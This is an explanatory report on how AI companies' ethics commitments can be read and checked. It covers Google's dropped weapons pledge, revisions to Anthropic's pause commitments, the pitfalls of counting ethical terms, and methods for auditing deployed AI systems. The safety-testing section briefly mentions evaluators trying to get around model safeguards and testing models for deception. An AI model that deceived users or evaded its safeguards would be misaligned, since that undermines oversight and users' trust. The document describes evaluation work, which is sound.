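A revision often reveals more than a single document because it shows an organisation rejecting wording it once accepted. Google's 2018 AI principles listed uses the company would not pursue. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces the principles to an outcry over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract to analyse drone footage with AI, which Google did not renew. De Laat treats Maven as a case of Google acting in spite of its principles, but on EPIC's account Google adopted them afterwards, in response. A researcher who gets the order wrong would count Maven as a breach of principles that Google had not yet adopted.

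Google's list was narrower than some summaries suggest. As Data Center Dynamics quotes it, the list ruled out weapons, along with any technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone injure them. It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms and technologies likely to cause overall harm. SiliconANGLE (2025) says the pledge covered any tool that "could be used" for weapons or surveillance. That wording would rule out much ordinary software, including most image recognition.

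Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In the replacement, as SiliconANGLE quotes it, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google says in the accompanying post, *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025), that it will assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" of specific work.

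Because the old text was a prohibition, an outsider who learned that Google was building a missile targeting system could have said that Google had broken its commitment, though "principal purpose" left room for argument about software with several uses. Under the new text, the outsider would also need to know how Google had weighed the benefits and risks, and Google does that weighing itself.

Google's post gives several reasons for updating the principles. It says that AI has become a general-purpose technology used by countless organisations, and that governments and standards bodies have published common frameworks since 2018. Google also points to a global competition for AI leadership, and argues that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. Only this last reason bears directly on weapons, and the post mentions neither weapons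 nor the deleted list. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish a motive.

The deletion shows that Google no longer wanted the prohibition to bind it. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) claims more in its title. Willingness is a fair inference, because a company with no interest in such work would have had little reason to drop the pledge, but Google did not announce it. The revision alone also can't show that Google built anything. Contracts and partnerships are better evidence of that. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and began to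 seek defence partnerships.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years. The table compares three versions of its policy.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | To pause or delay whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for a stronger model |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable |
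| 3.0 | February 2026 | To delay if necessary in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |

Both situations in version 3.0 involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

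This does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic would still have had to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 it may stop but has not promised to, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it remains free to stop. Anthropic recommends industry-wide safety measures but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

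The company defends leaving this case out. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement of the change:

- The thresholds in the policy turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
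- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not stepping in as it had hoped.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

Anthropic adds, reasonably, that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Researchers who looked only for the word "pause" would have rated that version above the one Anthropic adopted, even though its commitments would have meant little.

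Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this reading, Anthropic had promised not to go ahead without adequate safeguards unless it first changed the policy in public. Most readers probably took the 2023 wording as a much stronger promise, but the weaker one still has some value, and Anthropic kept it.

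The revision doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept the stronger promise. In May 2025, the company introduced the safeguards its policy required for more capable models, at what it calls reasonable cost. It says that when it changed the policy, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while competitors carried on.

Version 3.0 is also stricter in some respects. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. These reports don't replace a promise to stop, but coding the whole revision as a "weakening" would miss the added requirements.

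The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause, with some making their safeguards depend on what competitors do. One reviewer on its panel says that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its own framework. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several reviewers share its concerns. Because the institute is not a neutral observer, its reading is worth checking against the companies' texts, which anyone can do as long as the old versions are still available.

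Anthropic makes changes to its policy easier to trace than most companies do. It keeps every version since 2023 on a public page, whereas a reader of Google's 2025 post would not learn that the weapons pledge had existed. But Anthropic's record is least helpful for its biggest change. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for minor updates such as version 3.1 and none for version 3.0, which its change log describes only as "a comprehensive rewrite", with a link to the announcement. The announcement explains the new structure at length without using the word "pause", so a reader has to compare the old and new policies to find out what happened to the promise to pause.

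## When do counts of ethical language mislead?

Researchers often count words to track what an organisation cares about. Wilfley and colleagues did this with 424 articles that OpenAI put on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found a form of the word "ethics" in only 16 of them (3.8%). The table shows counts for three of their terms, all of which were zero in 2015. "Safe" includes "safety" and "safely".

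| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 13 | 16 | 30 | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Policy | 11 | 143 | 83 | 27 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a vocabulary of safety and "alignment" (making AI systems act as people intend) and, as a result, gave less attention to justice and social impact. They also report significant ethics washing.

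The "ethics" row adds up to 16, the number of articles that use the word. But five of those articles use it two or three times, so there must be between 21 and 26 mentions in all. The row may count articles rather than mentions, or it may leave out some forms of the word. The "safe" row clearly counts mentions, since 687 is more than the number of articles in the whole collection.

This makes little difference to the main comparison. "Safe" appears 1,688 times in total, at least 60 times as often as "ethics". Both counts come from the same articles, so the amount OpenAI published can't explain the gap. OpenAI plainly prefers to write about safety. These numbers provide much weaker support for the claims about change over time and ethics washing.

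### More text, more mentions

The counts are raw yearly totals, which Wilfley and colleagues do not adjust for how many articles or words OpenAI published each year. Mentions of "safe" rose by 79% between 2023 and 2024, but if OpenAI also published 79% more text, the word was no more common than before. The table also seems to show a drop of more than half in 2025, partly because the 2025 count doesn't cover the full year. At the same pace, a full year would have produced about 550 mentions, which is 20% below the 2024 figure.

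The missing adjustment for the amount of text published matters most for the claim that OpenAI "increasingly omits" an ethics vocabulary. The raw count for "ethics" was zero until 2019 and peaked in 2024. The claim could still be true if OpenAI's output grew faster than its use of the word, but showing this would require a rate, such as uses per thousand words.

Suppose a company uses the word "safety" 200 times in 20 documents one year and 400 times in 80 documents the next. The total has doubled, but mentions per document have fallen from 10 to 5. Someone could honestly report either figure, and the two would give opposite impressions of the company.

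Dividing by the number of documents can also mislead if their average length changes. If the 20 documents averaged 5,000 words and the 80 averaged 1,000, the company's rate rose from 2 mentions per thousand words to 5, even though mentions per document fell from 10 to 5. A rate per thousand words is usually the safest choice for a word count.

Length also affects the share of documents that contain a word. Wilfley and colleagues found a form of "ethics" in 31 of 180 OpenAI publications, mostly research papers. That is 17.2%, compared with 3.8% for web articles, and they suggest that academic readers expect some discussion of ethics. But research papers also tend to be longer. If mentions were scattered independently, a text five times as long as a web article would have a 1 − 0.962⁵, or 17.6%, chance of containing the word. That assumption is unlikely to be quite right, but a fivefold difference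 in length would be enough to explain the whole result.

Counts can also mislead in comparisons between countries, because a country can reach a high total simply by having many organisations that publish similar lists. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) extracted 521 occurrences of keywords such as "fairness" from published AI principles. The United States, which they describe as the country with the most principles, supplied 167 of them.

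Correcting for the number of documents can shrink an increase considerably without reversing it. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. The number of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose 23-fold, from 28 in 2020 to 643 in 2025. Their collection also grew, so the share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose only about 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%.

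### Words with more than one meaning

Most of OpenAI's 143 mentions of "policy" in 2017 concern reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, in which a "policy" is the rule the software follows to choose its next action. The table's peak for the word that year is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI was most interested in policy then. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this by looking at phrases such as "policy gradient". Similarly, part of the jump to 121 mentions of "safe" in 2019 probably comes from the name of Safety Gym, OpenAI's platform for testing software, which it was writing about that year.

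The article that uses "ethics" or "ethical" most often is OpenAI's (2024) announcement of Scott Schools as its chief compliance officer. One of its three uses is in Schools's former job title, Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer at Uber. The other two describe his advice on "ethics matters" at the US Department of Justice and his work as a federal prosecutor enforcing "legal and ethical conduct". These three uses make up more than a tenth of those on the website, and none concerns how OpenAI develops AI.

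The classic demonstration of this problem comes from finance. Researchers had measured a text's pessimism by counting words from a Harvard list of negative terms developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, applied the list to 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8% of the "negative" words they counted are not usually negative in finance. "Tax", "cost" and "liability" are routine accounting terms, "board" generally refers to the directors, and "vice" usually appears in "vice-president".

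Some of these errors, such as counting "tax" as negative, only add noise, because nearly every company uses the word. Others make whole industries seem more negative than they are. "Cancer" was among the ten most common negative words in reports from drug companies. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, the word "mine" accounted for more than a quarter of the negative count. A researcher who used the list to compare companies would partly be measuring what they sell.

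Loughran and McDonald then built their own list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in financial writing, such as "restated" and "litigation". They sorted the reports into five groups by their proportion of negative words and looked at share prices over the four days from filing. The Harvard list showed no pattern. With the financial list, companies whose reports had a higher proportion of negative words tended to have worse returns.

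Switching to another general-purpose list doesn't solve the problem. Loughran and McDonald (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, estimated that Diction, another popular tool, misclassifies about 83% of the words it counts as optimistic in annual reports. Two of the most frequent are "respect" and "security". Both could plausibly appear on a list of ethical terms, but a company can write "with respect to" or use "security" to mean a share without expressing any values.

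### New words for an old concern

A company's work on a subject can continue or decline whether or not the company still uses the word for it. One week before it announced that it had hired Schools, OpenAI published *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024). Its researchers gave ChatGPT identical requests from users with different names to see whether the names led to stereotyped answers. They reported harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of request on older models.

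The web page for this study of discrimination contains neither "ethics" nor "safety", so counting those words would give the study a score of zero and the hiring announcement a score of three.

One article doesn't refute the argument that OpenAI neglects justice in favour of safety. Wilfley and colleagues also looked at how OpenAI's papers use words such as "bias" and "discrimination", and judged that the company treats these issues as technical or reputational matters. Their reading is better evidence than the count for "ethics" because it depends on what the passages say. A stronger test would have people code every article by subject, whatever words it uses, and compare the share about discrimination or jobs from year to year.

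Counts of the labels OpenAI puts on its articles can mislead too. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the main text. It may have ignored ethics in the other 45 or discussed it in other terms. OpenAI can also change a label later, which would alter the count even if nobody had written anything new. Wilfley and colleagues found that it had moved one 2023 article from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

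The charge of ethics washing doesn't fit these results well, because the main finding is that OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics". The charge makes more sense if "safety" counts as ethical language, but it would still need evidence about what OpenAI did, which word counts can't provide. Wilfley and colleagues may be right about the company, but they leave the comparison of its language with its practice to future research.

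Writing tools can also change vocabulary. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) compared human writing with text from language models in genres such as fiction and answers to questions, and found that the models used "should" and "have to" less often. They did not test corporate documents, but if the same is true there, a company that began drafting its policies with a chatbot might appear to be weakening its obligations without having decided to change them.

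### Words that everyone uses

All of De Laat's 19 companies named fairness, so counting can't distinguish them on it. One statistical remedy is to give common words less weight. Loughran and McDonald multiplied each word's score by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. A word used by all 19 companies would get a weight of log(19/19), or zero. In the annual reports Loughran and McDonald studied, "loss" appeared in more than 90% of documents, so its score fell by more than 90%, while the score of the rare word "aggravates" rose about eightfold.

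In finance, the weighting reduced the errors from misclassified words so much that the Harvard list gave broadly similar results to the financial one. It would be less useful for judging ethical commitments, because a rare word isn't necessarily a sign of a serious commitment. A company that promised "algorithmic kindness" would score high just because the phrase is rare. To compare the 19 companies on fairness, someone would have to read what each one promised.

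### Copied text

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, often with a "model card" that describes the model's uses and limits. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 of these cards and found that about 64,000 (14%) mentioned risks. But 96% of those risk sections were identical to text in an original set of 2,672 cards. Counting cards therefore gives a figure about 24 times as high as counting distinct texts.

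Many shared models are modified versions of other models, so a developer may have good reason to copy a warning that still applies. Because of this copying, though, 64,000 cards are not evidence that 64,000 developers each thought about risk.

Counts of ethical language can mislead when the law requires companies to repeat the same words. Most US annual reports since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting law, include a standard certificate with words such as "fraud", "untrue" and "weaknesses". Loughran and McDonald left such attachments out of their word counts because every company signs much the same text. An AI law that prescribed the wording of a fairness notice would create the same problem for a count of "fairness".

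Whole documents can also appear twice. Jaworski and Sutton had 1,561 reports for 2025 from 884 companies, partly because some companies had filed the same report in two formats. To check whether this mattered, they calculated the figures by report and by company. AI risk appeared in 41.2% of reports and at 41.6% of companies, so the duplicates made almost no difference.

### "We aim to" and "we will"

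In a word count, "we aim to make our systems safe" counts the same as a promise that somebody could break. To address this, Jaworski and Sutton had a language model rate each passage on a three-level scale. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" is boilerplate, because almost any company could write it. A statement that AI regulation may affect the company's legal obligations is moderate, because it names an area of risk but gives no details. A substantive passage must explain how the risk arises and include something concrete, such as the company's budget for bringing three named systems into compliance with a law by a certain date.

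Although 41.2% of reports in 2025 mentioned AI risk, Jaworski and Sutton rated only 4.3% as substantive on the subject. They gave each report the rating that most of its risk passages received, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones would not count as substantive. The share of reports with at least one detailed passage is therefore probably higher than 4.3%. Most of the reports that mentioned AI risk (78.5%) were rated moderate rather than boilerplate.

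The share of concrete statements can fall even as their number rises. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, studied filings by large US companies in the S&P 500 and separated statements that a company was already using AI from plans and general discussion. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, passages about AI became 6.3 times as frequent per filing. Statements of actual use became 3.3 times as frequent, but their share of all AI passages fell from about 26% to 13%. Karasan calls this dilution. Companies' firm promises about ethics could be diluted in the same way, even as they become more numerous.

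A software search for words that sound binding can count forecasts as commitments. Loughran and McDonald made lists of strong terms, such as "must" and "will", and weak ones, such as "might" and "could". But "will" appears both in "AI will transform our industry", which is a forecast, and in "we will test our models", which is a commitment. No list of verbs can reliably separate the two, so someone has to apply a codebook to the whole sentence.

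In an invented example, two companies each publish 80 documents of similar length. Company A mentions safety in 400 passages and Company B in 160, so A leads both in total and per document. A researcher then reads all 560 passages. Each can earn a point for naming an action, a deadline, a threshold and a responsible person, but only if the company says it will do what the passage describes.

| | Company A | Company B |
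|---|---|---|
| Passages that mention safety | 400 | 160 |
| Name an action | 40 | 48 |
| Set a deadline | 10 | 32 |
| Give a threshold | 0 | 24 |
| Name a responsible person | 6 | 16 |
| **Total points** | **56** | **120** |

Company A wrote many sentences like "Safety is at the heart of everything we do", which scores zero. "We aim to test every model before release" also scores zero, because the company could fail to test a model and still say it had aimed to. Company B wrote sentences like "Our head of safety will test every model before release and will block any model that fails more than 1% of the tests", which earns all four points. Company A has 2.5 times as many mentions as Company B, but Company B has more than twice as many points.

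The total is only a rough guide. It gives a deadline the same weight as a threshold for no particular reason, so the researcher should publish all the rows. Company B may also have repeated a single threshold in 24 documents, which would be only one promise. And a precise threshold can be so lax that any model would pass.

It can also help to measure different kinds of strength separately. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of what companies write about climate change, measured separately whether a company made a commitment and whether it was specific, and the two did not always go together. An AI developer might similarly describe its tests in great detail without promising to repeat them, and a single score for strength would hide the difference.

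### Silence

A missing risk warning is as hard to interpret as a missing policy. In 2025, 918 of the 1,561 reports that Jaworski and Sutton examined did not mention AI as a risk. Some companies may have hardly used AI, and others may have discussed it in terms that were not on the researchers' list, such as "intelligent systems".

The rules for each type of company probably also affect how often reports mention AI risk. On AIM, London's market for smaller firms, 6.4% of company reports mentioned it, compared with 57.8% on the main market. Smaller firms may use less AI, but AIM companies also face lighter governance rules. The counts alone can't show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

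Counts mislead most clearly when they are used to measure harm. The language model marked passages in seven of the 9,821 reports as describing harm that AI had already caused. Jaworski and Sutton read them and found that only four of the reports described real incidents. AI surely went wrong more often than that at more than 1,300 companies over six years. They attribute the low number to companies reporting incidents elsewhere, and recommend looking at court filings, regulators' records and incident databases.

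### When a count is informative

Karasan's study of company filings shows what a useful count requires. Karasan calculated the rates across all 33,064 filings processed, including the many with no passages about AI. Karasan also fixed the search terms before applying them to the full collection, and didn't infer from a lack of matches that a company didn't use AI.

Karasan also found that the fall in the share of statements about actual use did not come from a change in the mix of documents. The share fell by 12.3 percentage points before correction, and by 13.4 points with the mix of industries and filing types held constant. In annual reports alone, it fell by 11.3 points.

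People still have to read some of the passages. Karasan used human labels for 1,000 of them to correct the language model's totals, weighting the sample to represent the full collection. These labels are the weakest part of the study because it has no measure of agreement between independent readers. A later AI-assisted review also changed labels in 68 of the first 200 passages. The changes suggest that the categories were hard to apply, though some may not have affected whether a passage counted as actual use.

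A similar study of ethical language could work well for questions about language. For example, researchers could count terms for discrimination per thousand words in the same type of document each year to see whether a company had started writing more about it, provided that someone had checked the search terms by hand.

What a report omits can be informative when disclosure is mandatory. If a law required every annual report to name the person responsible for AI safety, counting the reports without a name would measure how many companies had failed to disclose it.

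## How do auditors measure a deployed AI system?

To find out how a company's software treats people, auditors have to test it or go through the records of what it has done. Counting the companies that name a person responsible for AI safety can't show this, though it can show whether they obeyed a disclosure law.

### Who audits, and what they can see

An organisation can audit its own system or hire an outside auditor. Journalists, academics and regulators can also investigate a system uninvited. Internal auditors can usually see the most of the system, but they also have the most reason to judge it leniently. Diakopoulos thinks the value of an internal audit depends on how much power and independence the internal team has, and would call a product team's check of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance". Uninvited outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, but they can usually test a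 system only once it is on the market.

Most rules still let organisations assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found self-assessment in 90. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, including some that offer a choice between the two.

The kind of access an auditor has limits what the audit can find.

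| Access to | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Send inputs and record the answers | The reasons for the answers, and behaviour nobody thought to test |
| Records | Count past decisions and compare groups | Anything the organisation did not record |
| The model | Examine its internal calculations or train it further | How people use it |
| Staff and documents | Ask how people built, tested and approved the system | What the system does in use |

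**Black-box access** means access to a model's outputs alone, and **white-box access** means full access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places "grey-box" access between the two. A grey-box auditor might see the probability a language model assigned to each possible next word, but be unable to retrain the model.

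*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have the model and its documentation too. These positions are compatible, because the access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can tell from outputs alone whether a hiring tool prefers men's names, but needs the model to find out whether further training would remove a chatbot's safeguards, an example Diakopoulos gives.

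Auditors also have to decide whether to examine a model, a product that uses it, or the organisation behind it.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one detail that should not matter, such as whether the name is a man's or a woman's. OpenAI used the same idea to study how ChatGPT responds to users with different names.

Suppose an auditor sends a screening tool 1,000 pairs of CVs, with each pair identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's name on the other. The tool treats both applicants the same in 900 pairs, advances only the man in 70, and advances only the woman in 30. If the name made no difference, the last two numbers should be about equal, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The auditor should also submit some CVs twice unchanged, since a language model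 can give different answers to the same input.

If a hiring tool treats two CVs differently when only the name differs, that is strong evidence that the name affected the decision. But this kind of paired test can miss discrimination that works through other details. A tool that rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history would treat each pair identically, yet it could reject more women in practice if more women take time off to raise children. Invented CVs may also differ from those of real applicants. And a test of CVs can't show how a video interview tool scores a deaf speaker.

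### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Auditors can avoid the problem of invented applicants by analysing real decisions. They use the organisation's records to calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its members who advance. They then divide each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio, which should be at least 0.8 under the four-fifths rule.

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the tool just passes. If one fewer woman advanced, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail.

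For these 200 people, 0.8 is exact. The uncertainty arises when somebody uses the result to judge how the tool treats similar applicants in general. Statisticians usually calculate the margin of error on the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, which makes its errors lopsided. The standard error of the logarithm is approximately:

SE = √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

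The natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from −0.533 to 0.087. Converted back from logarithms, the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that puts women at a serious disadvantage and with one that slightly favours them.

With 10,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error is ten times smaller, and the interval narrows to about 0.78 to 0.83. This rules out equal selection rates, but the tool's long-run ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

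Sample size also affects a rule like HireVue's, which blocks a model only if its selection ratio falls below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. With 100 men and 100 women, and 50 men advancing, a standard test would find a significant difference only if 36 or fewer women advanced, a ratio of 0.72 or lower. A developer with little data could therefore release a model with a ratio of 0.74 without breaking the rule. With 10,000 people in each group, the difference would be significant even at a ratio of 0.95, which passes the four-fifths rule.

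The impact ratio can look reassuring when a tool passes nearly everyone. If the tool passes 99 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.91, but the tool rejects women ten times as often as men. An auditor should publish the counts as well as the ratio so that readers can see this.

Real decisions depend on the employer's pass mark and who chose to apply, as well as on the software. Some records also lack the applicants' race or sex.

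The four-fifths rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to withdraw. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, though the EEOC says other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change.

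The Civil Rights Act would still apply after withdrawal. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) points out that, under the act, any screening device must still be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, opposes the administration's wider attack on this part of the law. An impact ratio can't show whether a device measures what the job requires, but can only suggest where someone should check.

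### Error rates, and why measures of fairness conflict

An auditor who knows which applicants could do the job can also count the tool's mistakes. The **false negative rate** is the share of able applicants whom the tool rejects. The **false positive rate** is the share of unable applicants whom it advances. Comparing these rates between groups shows whether the tool makes either mistake more often for one group than another.

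In an invented example, 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants could do the job. The tool makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job | 60 | 40 |
| Able and advanced | 48 | 32 |
| Unable but advanced | 4 | 6 |
| **False negative rate** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **False positive rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Selection rate** | **52%** | **38%** |
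| **Share of those advanced who are able** | **92%** | **84%** |

The tool is fair when measured by error rates, but it fails the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 38/52, or 0.73. Its recommendations are also less reliable for women than for men, as the last row shows.

This conflict does not come from a badly made tool. If b is the share of a group that can do the job, the group's selection rate is:

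b × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − b) × false positive rate

When both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves:

(difference in b) × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

In the example, the gap is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. It disappears only if the groups have equal shares of able applicants or if the two error rates add up to 1, which would make the tool no better than picking at random. A perfect tool would widen the gap, advancing 60 men and 40 women, for a ratio of 0.67.

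The employer could close the gap by advancing 14 more women. Even if those 14 included all eight able women the tool had rejected, the other six would be unable to do the job. In that case, the false negative rate for women would fall to zero while the rate for men stayed at 20%, and the false positive rate for women would double to 20%. Advancing only four more women would raise the ratio to 0.8, but it would still make the error rates unequal.

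Another standard, individual fairness, requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. A tool can satisfy both this standard and equal selection rates if the groups have the same mix of qualifications, so Mökander and Floridi (2022) slightly overstate the conflict when they call the two standards "mutually exclusive" in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. When the groups' qualifications differ, equalising selection rates can mean giving a man and a woman with the same score different results.

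A company can't choose a measure by mathematics alone, because the right choice depends largely on why the groups differ. If only 40 women count as able because biased managers underrated the others, equal error rates would preserve the managers' bias. A company that promises to be "fair" without naming a measure could calculate several and publish the one it passes. The promise is much easier to check if the company names the measure and the acceptable gap before anyone sees the results.

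Error rates are also hard to obtain in hiring. An employer can see how well its new staff perform, but it rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Auditors can instead compare a hiring tool's scores with experts' ratings of the same interviews. But HireVue trains its scoring model on such ratings, so the comparison could show that the model copied the experts accurately without revealing any prejudice the experts had.

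### Simulated users and donated data

Systems such as social media feeds keep adjusting what they show a person based on what that person clicks, so an auditor may need to watch them over time. One way is to create accounts and have scripted software operate them. For example, an auditor could set up two accounts that differ only in their stated sex, have both click on the same posts for a month, and record which job advertisements each one is shown.

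As in a paired test, the auditor controls everything the accounts do. But real people don't follow scripts, and the platform might treat the accounts differently if it detects that they are automated. Some of these studies also break a platform's terms of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection, or "safe harbours", for researchers who do such work in good faith.

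Diakopoulos prefers data that real users donate from their own accounts, because it shows what the system did in normal use. But donors choose to take part, so they may differ from other users. Their accounts also differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes it harder to tell why they saw different things. Using both methods makes sense if the auditor has the resources. Donated data can show that women see fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs, and simulated accounts can then test whether the sex stated on an account is the cause.

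### Safety testing

For the most capable general-purpose models, auditors mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for tendencies such as deceiving users. They give the model tasks, try to get around its safeguards and score the results.

An audit that finds no failures shows only that the failure rate is likely to be low. If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about one time in 20. At a million similar requests a day, that would mean about 10,000 failures. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but people who want to misuse a model will keep looking for requests that work.

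The tests can also miss some of the model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues explain that a public product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that request limits can leave evaluators with too little data. Evaluators therefore often ask for a version without safeguards. Evaluators may also have little time. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

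SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, asks for versions of a model with and without safeguards. It also keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the questions it has shared. A model that did much better on the shared questions might have been trained on the answers.

For some tests, auditors need accounts that look like everyone else's, so more access is not always better. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that special treatment would spoil a test of whether a company notices someone splitting a harmful task across several accounts.

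Developers also keep changing their products after the tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that each audit state the conditions under which it stops being valid. They found that outside assessors mostly measured what models could do and seldom verified specific company claims, partly because many were too vague.

### What the AstraZeneca audit could see

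An audit can also examine an organisation's AI ethics without testing any AI. Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, as it prepared for and underwent such an audit. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people.

AstraZeneca published its AI ethics principles in November 2020. It then turned them into more specific requirements, produced guidance for staff and set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI. In late 2021, it hired a professional services firm to check how far the company had adopted the principles. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work. The auditors reviewed how the company governed AI overall, then examined selected projects more closely by interviewing managers and developers and reading samples of their documentation.

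A process audit like this can find problems that testing a model would not. Some parts of the company did not know about the requirements document, even during the audit. Research staff tended to understand "risk" as risk to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. People also disagreed about which systems the principles covered. One manager said their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques. AstraZeneca dealt with this by listing examples. The principles did not cover a routine statistical test, but they did cover an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial.

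The audit also prompted some of the changes it was meant to check for, because managers told their teams about the principles while preparing for it. This helped AstraZeneca, but the auditors may have seen the company when it was paying more attention to the principles than usual.

The auditors who assessed AstraZeneca did not examine code, datasets or the models' outputs in detail. One employee asked what the questions about assumptions and documentation had "to do with AI". This criticism was partly justified, because AstraZeneca's fairness principle covers the "outcome distribution" of its systems as well as their design. The auditors could find out whether a team had a procedure for checking outcomes, but not whether patients of different ethnic groups got equally accurate results.

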